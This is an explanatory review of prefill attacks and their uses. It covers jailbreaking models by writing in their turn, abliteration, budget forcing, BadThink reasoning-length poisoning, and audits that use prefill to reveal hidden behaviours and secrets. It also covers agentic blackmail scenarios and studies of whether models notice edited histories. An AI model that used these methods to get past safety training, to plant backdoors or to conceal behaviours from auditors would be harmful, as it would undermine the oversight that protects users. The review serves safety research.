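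When given unsafe reasoning taken from another model, the two original models gave safe answers 45% and 49% of the time. This rose to 79% and 81% after reinforcement learning without planted reasoning, and to 99% and 98% with it. The models trained with planted reasoning still answered safely at least 96% of the time when the attacker replaced the whole reasoning block, and 97% of the time when the attacker restarted the reasoning three times. Their mathematics scores held up, and they refused fewer harmless requests than after ordinary training. Planting safe reasoning during training instead made the models less safe than planting none, probably because they could earn the reward by following it.

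These scores cover only the final answer. FAR.AI found that reasoning models often put harmful content in their reasoning and then refuse, and a test of this kind would record such a response as safe. Peng and colleagues' method may well reduce harmful reasoning too, but a model can earn a reward for its final answer even if its reasoning is harmful.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test against varied prefills, which were generated from FAR.AI's 23 types. It trained models to respond to a prefilled request as they would to the same request without the prefill. This lowered the attack rate, the rise in compliance that a prefill causes, to an average of 0.0% over two models. For one of them, Gemma-3-27B, the rate had been 52 percentage points. Training Gemma against other problems, such as flattery or ordinary jailbreaks,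 lowered its rate only to between 34 and 40 points.

Three related methods, which match the model's internal states instead of its outputs, did not work at all. They compare the states over the text that both versions share, which here is the request. A prefill comes after the request and doesn't change those states, so there was almost nothing to train on.

A rate of zero is impressive, but the training and the test used the same 23 types of prefill. An attacker can invent a new type or tailor one to the model, as FAR.AI did for gpt-oss.

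Defences that do not specifically train on prefills have had mixed results. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) found that after standard safety fine-tuning, an affirmative opening still raised average attack success to 65.12% on Gemma2-2B and 42.64% on Llama3.1-8B. With its own method, which trains a model to internalise a safe role, the increases were much smaller on most of the models tested. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut average prefill success over five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but success on Llama3-8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%.

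Some methods add a safety check to the model's output. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to plan an answer and then check it, and reports that prefilling lowered safety by only 3.68% on average. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment and a decision before it responds. This gives the model a better chance of reaching the right decision, but someone who controls the tokens can omit the check or write its verdict themselves. FAR.AI did both to gpt-oss. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* also suggests rejecting user messages that contain special tokens, which helps only when someone other than the attacker runs the software.

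The same is true of the use of control tokens in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025). If software reinserts the tokens that open the assistant's turn partway through an answer, the model's internal state at that point clearly shows whether the text so far is harmful. A company that hosts an open-weight model could use this to stop bad answers, but someone running the model at home would not install it.

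No training method has solved the problem yet. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to three models. No method produced robust refusals that were easy to correct with small edits and left general ability intact.

### Does blocking prefill matter if the weights are public?

A sceptic can reply that blocking prefill on a local model achieves little, because anyone who can prefill the model can also change it, which is easier. There is strong evidence for this. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. Harmful fine-tuning also worked on the version trained to recover from bad starts, though often somewhat less well. They found a fine-tuning procedure that protects the first few tokens and keeps attack success at 4.6%, but an attacker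 with the weights has no reason to use it. FAR.AI's own method began with a downloaded model that no longer refused, so an attacker who copied the method would already have such a model.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared prefill with weight editing by Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration. They scored the harmfulness of responses from 0 to 1 under each method. These are the results for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

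| Version | Harm under prefill | Harm under Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.101 | 0.847 |
| LAT, an earlier defence | 0.002 | 0.862 |
| INSEP | 0.022 | 0.171 |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) nearly eliminated harmful output under prefill attacks but gave no useful protection against abliteration. An attacker could therefore switch to abliteration and lose only the time it takes to run.

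Prefill still matters because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, some of which accept prefills. Users of those services can write in the model's turn but can't edit its weights, so blocking prefill or training against it removes an attack they can't easily replace. On gpt-oss, prefill also gave better answers than abliteration, so the two are not always interchangeable.

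The training also makes models more resistant to other attacks, and a developer could justify it on those grounds alone. After Qi and colleagues' recovery training, the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same 330 harmful requests. The success rate of an attack that only varies the sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Peng and colleagues' models became more resistant to ordinary jailbreaks that use no prefill.

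The sceptic also assumes that weight edits will always be easy. INSEP, an early attempt to make them harder, trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction, which leaves little difference for abliteration to use. It also includes recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. If such defences improve, prefill could become the easiest attack left, and developers would need to block both prefill and weight edits.

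They are a long way from this. INSEP's prefill test used a generic affirmative opening, which had little effect even on the undefended model, and Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning. For now, the sceptic is mostly right about determined attackers who hold the weights. Recovery training requires few resources and is worth doing, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model should assume that some users will get it to answer anything it can.

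## Cutting reasoning short or extending it: budget forcing and thinking budgets

Companies that run models often write in the reasoning block themselves, usually to control costs. A model can use far more tokens for reasoning than for the answer, and providers charge for all of them. At the price Anthropic lists for Claude Opus 5.5, $20 per million output tokens, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost 20 cents, even if the developer never sees the text. An operator who controls the token string can insert the end-of-reasoning token early, or delete it when it appears so that the model keeps reasoning.

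### Budget forcing in s1

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the term "budget forcing" for both shortening and extending a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. To shorten the resulting model's reasoning, their software inserted the token that ends reasoning at a chosen limit. To extend it, the software replaced that token with "Wait".

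In one of their examples, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets two and tries to stop. After the inserted "Wait" it rereads the question, counts again and gets three. The word probably works because people who write "Wait" in the middle of a calculation have usually noticed a mistake, so a correction is a likely continuation.

The best result on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, was 56.7%, up from 50.0% without budget forcing. The test has only 30 problems, so this was a gain of two. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words to append, blocking the end token twice with each.

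| What the software did | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| blocked the end token, added nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| added "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| added "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm", a difference that could easily be chance. Blocking the end token without adding a word lowered two of the three scores, so extra length alone did not help. The gains levelled off at about six insertions, and blocking the end token too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

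*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later replaced "Wait" with a new control token and trained only its embedding. The trained token beat "Wait" on tasks where "Wait" already helped, but had no significant benefit elsewhere.

In the s1 experiments, writing tokens into the model's reasoning limited its length better than asking for shorter reasoning. When the prompt stated a maximum number of tokens, only 40% of test runs stayed within it, because the model could not count tokens reliably. Budget forcing kept every run within the limit.

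### A budget enforced by the server

Alibaba built this kind of control into its Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the user can set a limit on the length of the reasoning. When the model reaches that limit, the software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence in the model's voice, which mentions the user's limited time and ends "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." The end tag follows, and the model writes its answer.

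Suppose the budget is 60 tokens and the question is what a customer pays for three lamps at $24.50 each, with 10% off and $5 for delivery. By token 60 the model has worked out that the lamps cost $73.50 and the discount is $7.35. The software inserts the closing sentence and the tag. The model can still subtract the discount and add the delivery charge in the visible answer, arriving at $71.15. If the developer's program accepts only a bare number, the model can't write out these steps and is more likely to get the total wrong.

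In the notation used for prefill, the answer a comes from

a ~ P_M( · | x, r₁, …, r_B, c)

where x is the question, r₁ to r_B are the model's own reasoning up to the budget B, and c is the closing text from the server. The closing text is a short prefill, and its claim about the user's limited time may well be false. The user may have said nothing about time.

Alibaba did not train Qwen3 to answer from interrupted reasoning. According to the Qwen3 report, this ability emerged after the model had learned to answer both with full reasoning and with none.

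An abrupt stop can leave a sentence unfinished, so some software makes the model more likely to end its reasoning as it approaches the limit. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) used a program that counts reasoning tokens and, near 95% of the budget, raises the probability of a line break and the end tag. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, the program forces both.

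Some models need a reasoning budget to be usable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 never closed their reasoning on a noticeable share of prompts. They filled the available context and scored close to zero on benchmarks. The solution was a 32,000-token budget enforced by vLLM, a common program for serving open models.

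A budget that is too small removes much of the benefit of reasoning. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on a cooperation task built around a simulated bomb, with 216 episodes per setting. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no limit. Compared with no reasoning, the limited budget cut timeouts from 75 to 41 but raised wrong actions from 97 to 109, so many of the teams that now acted in time still acted wrongly.

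### Leaving the reasoning block empty

Qwen3 treats a thinking budget of zero as a separate mode, which a developer selects with a setting in the chat template. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the template then prefills an empty pair of reasoning tags, and that the model has learned to answer directly after them. Users can also switch modes by typing a flag in their message, and the model follows the most recent flag.

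The cost of skipping the reasoning depends on the task. These are scores from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* for the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B.

| Test | Subject | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 80.3 | 37.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | programming | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 98.0 | 91.2 |
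| MMLU-Redux | general knowledge | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard | open-ended requests | 95.6 | 96.1 |

The two modes used different sampling settings and, for programming, different prompts, but the differences on hard mathematics and logic are far too large for that to explain them. For much everyday work, though, an operator can turn reasoning off to save tokens and lose little performance. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) ran its main experiments on Qwen3-32B without reasoning because reasoning raised exact matches on its 2,417 examples only from 96.1% to 97.6%, which did not justify the cost and delay.

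Operators can also improvise an empty reasoning block on a model whose developer never intended one. NoThinking, a 2025 technique, fills the block with a dummy sentence stating that the reasoning is finished. Models can perform worse with an improvised block than with an official off setting. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) gave several models an empty thought while the rest of the prompt still indicated that reasoning was on. Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower on images and video than with their official off setting. Skipping the reasoning can also weaken a model's refusals, as the gpt-oss results showed.

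Thinking Intervention, a 2025 technique, inserts guidance into the reasoning, such as a reminder of a formatting rule or of whose instructions take priority. The model then processes this text as its own conclusion. Qwen3's closing sentence and the words in the s1 comparison are minimal examples. Such guidance can help, but an operator can insert a false premise in the same way.

### Hosted models: from a number to a level

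Anthropic used to let developers set the budget as a number, `budget_tokens`. A developer could allow Claude 10,000 tokens of reasoning but could not choose any of the words. Anthropic deprecated the setting with the 4.6 models, and models from 4.7 onwards return an error if a request includes it. According to Anthropic's migration guide for the Mythos models, the number "has no direct replacement".

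Developers now choose an effort level instead, and Claude decides how long to reason on each request. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The level affects the whole response, so at low effort Claude also makes fewer and shorter tool calls.

The level still reaches the model as tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the server writes the effort value into the prompt, much as the system segment of gpt-oss includes a reasoning level. The developer picks from a short list, and Anthropic decides how each option appears in the prompt.

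OpenAI and Google offer similar settings. The table draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, guides from OpenAI and Google Cloud, and the reference pages of LangChain, a library for building applications on models.

| Provider | Levels | Separate token limit for reasoning | Turning reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | only on older models | error on Opus 5.5 and on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; allowed on Haiku 5.5 up to high effort |
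| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max, depending on the model | no; developers can limit total output | error on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Google | low, medium, high on Gemini 3 | yes on Gemini 2.5 and earlier; deprecated since | impossible on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro |

All three companies have removed the option to turn off reasoning from some of their strongest models, but some smaller models keep it. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model, still accepts "none". Developers can turn off the reasoning before Claude Sonnet 5.5's response, but only at high effort or below. The Claude apps are stricter than the API, since users also can't turn off thinking on Haiku 5.5 or Opus 5.

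The documentation does not explain the switch's removal. One reason may be that models behave less reliably without reasoning. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 with thinking disabled occasionally writes a tool call as plain text or leaves internal tags in its visible answer. With thinking disabled, Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer has asked for JSON output.

Anthropic has also closed some indirect ways to skip the reasoning. One was forced tool use, which made the response start with the tool call. Developers used to suppress thinking by asking Claude to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests this did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

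### What developers gave up

The most practical loss for developers is the ability to stop the reasoning at a set limit and still get an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI now direct developers who want a hard limit to cap total output, which includes both the reasoning and the answer. If the model reaches that cap while still reasoning, the response ends without an answer.

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) measured how much such a cap can reduce accuracy. It gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 school mathematics problems with a cap of 256 tokens. The model solved 87.5% without reasoning and 18.0% with it. With reasoning, 98.6% of responses hit the cap, and the few that finished were all correct. The reasoning was fine, but the cap stopped the model before it could state its conclusion. The two modes reached the same accuracy only at a cap of 2,048 tokens.

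Few developers would set a cap that low on a hosted model, but the same failure occurs at higher limits on hard problems. OpenAI warns that a request can use up its token allowance before any visible text appears, and the developer still pays. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. A server that inserts an end token at the limit, as Qwen3's does, avoids the empty response, but the answer may be worse than if the model had finished reasoning.

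Effort levels are also harder to compare across models than token counts. A budget of 10,000 tokens meant the same amount of text on each model that shared a tokenizer, but Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level. The default level also changed, from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. Anthropic advises developers to test all the levels again when they change models.

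The main argument for levels is that a fixed budget restricts a model only on the questions where it would otherwise reason longest, and reasoning often helps most on those questions. The *Sanzaru* results fit this: the 4,096-token limit produced only about a quarter of the improvement from unlimited reasoning. A model that sets its own length can reason briefly on easy requests and use the saved tokens on hard ones. Anthropic says this approach reliably performs better in its internal evaluations, but gives no figures on the documentation page.

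The exchange is probably good for most developers, since few knew the right number of tokens for each request. Security is a weaker argument for it. Providers have good reason to block prefill in the reasoning, since it lets outsiders write there, but `budget_tokens` only set a number. Providers could bring back a reasoning limit without giving anyone new access to the reasoning block, because their own servers would insert the end token.

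### Attacks on the length of reasoning

Making a model reason for too long wastes the operator's money and slows the service for everyone. The 2025 OverThink attack does this from outside the model by hiding demanding puzzles such as Sudoku in documents the model is likely to retrieve. The model then works on the puzzles as well as the user's question. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider this attack brittle and easy to neutralise, though they were also arguing for their own attack.

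BadThink puts the behaviour into the weights. The attacker must alter part of the data someone uses to fine-tune a model, for instance by poisoning a public dataset. In the altered examples, the question contains a trigger (an ordinary instruction in unusual wording), and the reasoning starts with a long, fluent passage that adds no logical step. Liu and colleagues used another model to write these passages and refine them until they sounded natural. They tested the attack on six open-weight reasoning models, altering 10% to 40% of the training data.

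A run counted as a success if the reasoning was more than twice its normal median length, and in nearly all settings every run succeeded. On MATH-500, reasoning grew to more than 17 times its usual length for some models, with little effect on accuracy. At the Opus 5.5 price, a 17-fold increase would raise the cost of reasoning that normally takes 2,000 tokens from 4 cents to 68 cents. An operator who checks only whether answers are correct would not notice the extra cost until they were billed.

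A thinking budget limits how many extra tokens such an attack can make the model generate, but it may make the answers worse. BadThink's filler comes before the useful reasoning, so if the budget runs out during the filler, the model answers having done almost none of that reasoning.

The opposite attack ends the reasoning early. A company that resells access to an open-weight model could do this to save on computing, and its customers would get faster but worse answers to hard questions. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the largest model scored 57 points lower on AIME 2025 without reasoning, which suggests how large the loss could be. Customers would be unlikely to notice on simple requests, especially if the service hides the reasoning.

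This can also happen by accident. If a developer changes the thinking setting between Claude's tool call and the return of the result, Anthropic's server disables thinking for that request without reporting an error. Anthropic advises developers to check whether the response contains thinking blocks.

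## Researchers who edit a model's words: audits and the AISI study of prefill awareness

Safety researchers also write in a model's turn, usually to put the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself. A model trained to conceal something won't normally begin a sentence that reveals it, and a well-behaved model seldom starts the misconduct that a researcher wants to see it continue. Researchers use prefill to write these beginnings themselves. Many of these tests assume that the model treats the inserted words as its own, but research from 2026 shows that some models can distinguish inserted words from their own.

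### Finding the topics a model avoids

A fixed test of refusals covers only the topics its designers thought of. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tried to list everything a model refuses to discuss. Their crawler starts with the phrase "a sensitive topic" and prefills the opening of a numbered list of forbidden topics, which the model continues. The crawler keeps the first ten entries and drops duplicates.

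A model that has to write such a list will put something on it, so the crawler checks each entry without the prefill. The model writes six requests about the topic and then tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half, the topic counts as forbidden and the crawler can use it to start another round.

Rager and colleagues first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, whose published safety training data covers 36 topics. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of them, or 83% (the paper's abstract gives 31). Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so prefill added little. Prefill helped much more on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where the crawler found that the model refused topics sensitive for the Chinese government, such as human rights and protests. Direct questions did not reveal these refusals.

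The crawler also revealed a mistake by Perplexity, an AI search company that had released a supposedly uncensored version of the DeepSeek model. A compressed copy still refused ten groups of political topics, while the uncompressed model refused none. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed model but was serving the compressed one to customers. It had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

### Getting a model to reveal what it conceals

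To measure how well prefill uncovers secrets, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep three kinds of secret: a code word, an encoded instruction in the prompt, and the user's gender. For example, a model with the gender secret gives advice suited to a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller model acts as auditor and guesses the secret from the output.

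When the researchers prefilled the start of a confession, the auditor identified the encoded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. Making the model write the user's next message also worked more than 90% of the time, probably because the training in secrecy applied mainly to the assistant's turns. Neither method worked well on the code word, which training had strongly suppressed, but asking for the word in another language helped.

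Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be easier to extract than those that arise in ordinary development. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore used Chinese models that give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally tell the truth. On 90 test questions, prefilling a natural opening brought out more true facts from two Qwen3 models. The most reliable methods were removing the chat template, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on unrelated honesty data. No method eliminated false answers, and prefill increased them on one of the models, so an auditor still has to check what a prefilled model confesses.

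An auditor usually doesn't know what kind of secret to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess, even when their responses were prefilled. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run.

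| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| prefill and similar tools, used directly by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| prefill, with another model writing many varied openings | 51.6% |
| user turns written by the model, with the same help | 53.2% |
| plain text without a chat template, with the same help | 58.0% |

Access to prefill did not help an agent that had to invent its own openings. Assisted versions of the agent did better, but mostly on models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The gains largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. A developer's model with a real hidden aim might resemble either group, so a clean result from a prefill audit is weak evidence that the model has no hidden aim.

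### Editing reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it

If a model's written reasoning produces its answer, changing a step should change the answer in a predictable way. If the answer stays the same, some other computation may have produced it, and people who monitor the written reasoning could miss how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it.

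Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used invented names so that the model could not rely on memory. Suppose the prompt contains the facts that Velt is Grun's teacher, Osp is Velt's rival, and Mib is Tarn's rival, and the question is who is the rival of Grun's teacher. The model writes "Velt" as its first step and answers "Osp". If the researcher changes that step to "Tarn", a model that uses its stated step should answer "Mib".

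With Qwen3-4B, such edits produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. But the model might have noticed the new name and followed it, even if it doesn't normally depend on that step. So Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tried leaving the text alone and replacing the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run in which it had written the other name. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations in a random place. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Their method may account for part of the gap between 88.2% and 76.9%, though, because even changing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

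Text edits can also understate the effect of reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model acting as an agent can blackmail someone. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as an ethical doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or contexts barely changed the blackmail rate. The researchers then had the model regenerate the sentence until it produced one with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

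An inserted doubt fits the surrounding reasoning if the model would plausibly have written it itself. Models often ignored or quickly overrode doubts that they were unlikely to have written. A researcher who inserted only sentences they had written themselves could wrongly conclude that ethical doubts don't influence the model's decision.

### The AISI study of prefill awareness

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took part in the most detailed study of whether models notice such edits, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026). The paper distinguishes two responses. Detection means the model, when asked, says someone else inserted text in its turns. Resistance means it moves away from the position in the inserted text, whether or not it mentions the source.

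A model may reject harmful text simply because it is harmful, so the researchers used 1,527 harmless questions about the model's preferences, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it for a model only if that model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions. Eight models had enough stable preferences and accepted prefill: three Claude 4.5 models, two Gemini models, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

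For a model that prefers indie games, the inserted text argued for blockbusters in one of three places:

- **Reasoning.** The model received the start of a train of thought, cut off in mid-sentence.
- **Direct answer.** It received roughly the first 25 words of its answer.
- **Earlier turn.** It received a complete answer from a supposed previous round, and the user then asked for a final choice.

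In a comparison condition, the text argued for the option the model already preferred. After each response, the researchers asked the model whether all its earlier words were its own. The model could answer only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first.

They report detection as balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of tampered text flagged + share of genuine text accepted)

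A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on tampered reasoning and never flagged genuine text, so it must have detected about 35% of the edits. It resisted 48.6% of the edits. Its scores on the other two kinds of tampering were lower, down to about 55%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost no tampering.

Detection and resistance often came apart in Opus 4.5, as these shares of all its trials show.

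| Where the text was inserted | Flagged it but still followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

In a quarter of the tampered-reasoning trials, the edit failed to steer the model and the model said nothing about it. A researcher who only asks whether the model noticed would miss these trials. Across all models and conditions, the measures of steering and noticing had almost no correlation (0.08).

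The 35% is a low estimate of what Opus 4.5 can detect, since the model caught 95% of tampered reasoning under the strongest prompting Wang and colleagues tried. Letting the model reason before answering the question about tampering raised its scores considerably, as did explaining how prefill works and what signs to look for. A warning at the start of the conversation raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, but it also made the model more likely to abandon its own position when the earlier turn was genuine, from 1% of cases to 12%.

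### What gives an edit away

Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. This had little effect on resistance but raised the odds of detection nearly fivefold for Opus 4.5 and about 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently because the Claude models recognise unfamiliar style.

Resistance depended mostly on whether the prefilled text contradicted the model's preference. For Opus 4.5, the odds of resistance were about 32 times higher when it did, and all eight models showed the same pattern. A model with a strong preference tends to return to it, so much of the resistance may have nothing to do with recognising an edit.

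The headline figure for reasoning has another weakness. Anthropic's API did not let outsiders prefill Claude's real reasoning, so the researchers put a visible thinking tag in the answer instead. Of Opus 4.5's explanations of how it had detected these edits, 97% cited an odd structure, mainly the tag, which it rarely writes for casual questions. The result shows that Opus 4.5 can notice a clumsy edit, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model would notice an edit inside the native reasoning block, which only Anthropic can make.

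### Stray tags and disowned work

The same paper tested long transcripts of the kind safety evaluators use. In one type, the history shows the model already doing something seriously wrong, and the evaluation tests whether it continues. Asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 said the earlier turns were not its own in 88% of these histories. This test had no proper control, because the researchers could not readily get the model to produce such misconduct itself. The model may therefore have disowned the turns because they were bad, without recognising that it hadn't written them.

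The 17,835 harmless transcripts had a control, but the results were inconsistent. Opus 4.5 distinguished its own work from others' work fairly well on programming tasks and hardly at all in chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded.

One clue came from Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, which sometimes added hidden tags to messages written by GPT-5.2 when it reloaded saved conversations. The tags were visible only in the raw API requests, so a researcher reading the transcript would not have seen them. Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the messages were not its own, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags.

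Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" for almost every programming transcript, including most of its own successful ones. Yet it scored highest of 14 models in a more controlled test, in which the researchers replaced single turns in 2,772 otherwise identical conversations. Its score of 0.80 means that, given one replaced and one original turn, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. A model can rank turns by suspicion quite well and still set its threshold so low that it answers "not me" to nearly everything. Evaluators who count only the "not me" answers would greatly overestimate how well such a model recognises edits.

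Models seldom mentioned a replaced turn unprompted. When asked only to continue the conversation, just Opus 4.5 and 4.6 commented on the replacement.

In safety testing, a developer who sees a model decline to continue planted misconduct could wrongly conclude that it would also stop its own. The model may have stopped only because it recognised the history as someone else's. Anthropic's audits, which insert complete harmful turns, have this problem too. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure detection and resistance separately and make insertions more realistic. Imitating examples of the model's own writing made it less likely to detect the insertions.

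### Recognition that a model doesn't report

A study from May 2026 suggests that realistic style won't be enough. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain a model is about its next token. If the model gives each possible token v the probability p(v), its entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

which is near zero when one token is almost certain. Chat models had three to four times lower entropy when continuing their own text than when continuing other text. In a comparison of five models that had answered the same questions, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. A base model, before chat training, did not show it.

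Entropy also rose when the inserted text was the model's own writing but not what it had been about to say. When Llama-3.1-70B is asked to think of a food, it settles on a topic before its first word. The researchers gave it this request but prefilled the start of an answer it had written to a request about haggis. It continued with more uncertainty than when the request was about haggis.

The model could also report such prefills when asked. For five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had prefilled its answer. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the user's message with one from the request about haggis (or the matching topic). The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The model seems to compare what it wrote with what it had planned from the request. This comparison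 did not use the internal signal of surprise that influences entropy, so a model can react to an edit through one mechanism without detecting it through the one behind its reports.

This weakens any test that treats a model's silence as proof that the edit went unnoticed. A model can behave differently after an inserted opening than after writing the same words itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, so the size of the effect in current agents is unknown.

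In some experiments the model fails to notice the change, and its own account doesn't reveal it. In a November study, *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) changed activations and left the text alone. For example, while a model read a request for a haiku about a cellphone, Ou added the internal pattern the model forms when it is about to write about quarks. When asked to quote the request, the six open-weight models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems could be clearly scored, 99% of the haiku were about the injected topic.

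Warnings barely helped. Even when the prompt restated the true topic, fewer than 5% of answers returned to only that topic. In 29% of the warned cases on one 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning contained a made-up explanation for the conflict, that the user had made a mistake or changed their mind.

Ou's result supports the assumption that a model can't tell it has been edited, but only for edits to activations. When Ou put the false topic in the prompt as ordinary text, the same warning corrected the model. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones with better introspection might do better. Researchers who edit activations should check the effect from outside, against the original prompt, because the model's reasoning will support the altered version.

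### What outside researchers can still do

Most of this work used open-weight models, where researchers need no permission and can do much more than with closed models. Those without the necessary hardware can use shared platforms such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, funded by the US National Science Foundation, which supported Rager and colleagues' experiments.

| Experiment | Open weights | Closed model through a message API |
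|---|---|---|
| Insert complete earlier turns | yes | usually, with some limits when the history includes reasoning |
| Start the model's next answer | yes | on some models only |
| Edit or restart the native reasoning | yes | generally no |
| Have the model write the user's turn, or drop the chat template | yes | generally no |
| Read or change activations | yes | no |

Access to prefill was already uneven before Anthropic withdrew it from new models. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) had to test OpenAI's models with complete inserted turns, a weaker method, because only Anthropic's API allowed prefilled answers. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider and found that 23 reliably continued an unfinished answer. They used two Gemini models, although Rager and colleagues had listed Gemini's API as not supporting prefill a year earlier. The newest Claude models in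 the main AISI experiment were from the 4.5 generation, and the tests of Opus 4.6 used complete turns.

Some auditors get special access before a model's release. According to Cywiński and colleagues, this is generally black-box access, meaning the auditor can send text and read the output but can't see the model's internals. They cite a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Anthropic has also left open the possibility of exceptions to its block on prefill.

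A provider could turn such exceptions into tiers. Any developer could insert complete turns, vetted researchers could also write the start of an answer and sample user turns, and a few auditors under contract could edit native reasoning and inspect activations. The best argument for tiers is that results from open models may not apply to the closed ones people use. Perplexity's error shows that even two copies of one model can behave differently, and nobody would have found the error by testing only the uncompressed copy. Without outside access, only the provider can check its claims about how its newest models respond to prefill, and those models may be the most likely to notice it.

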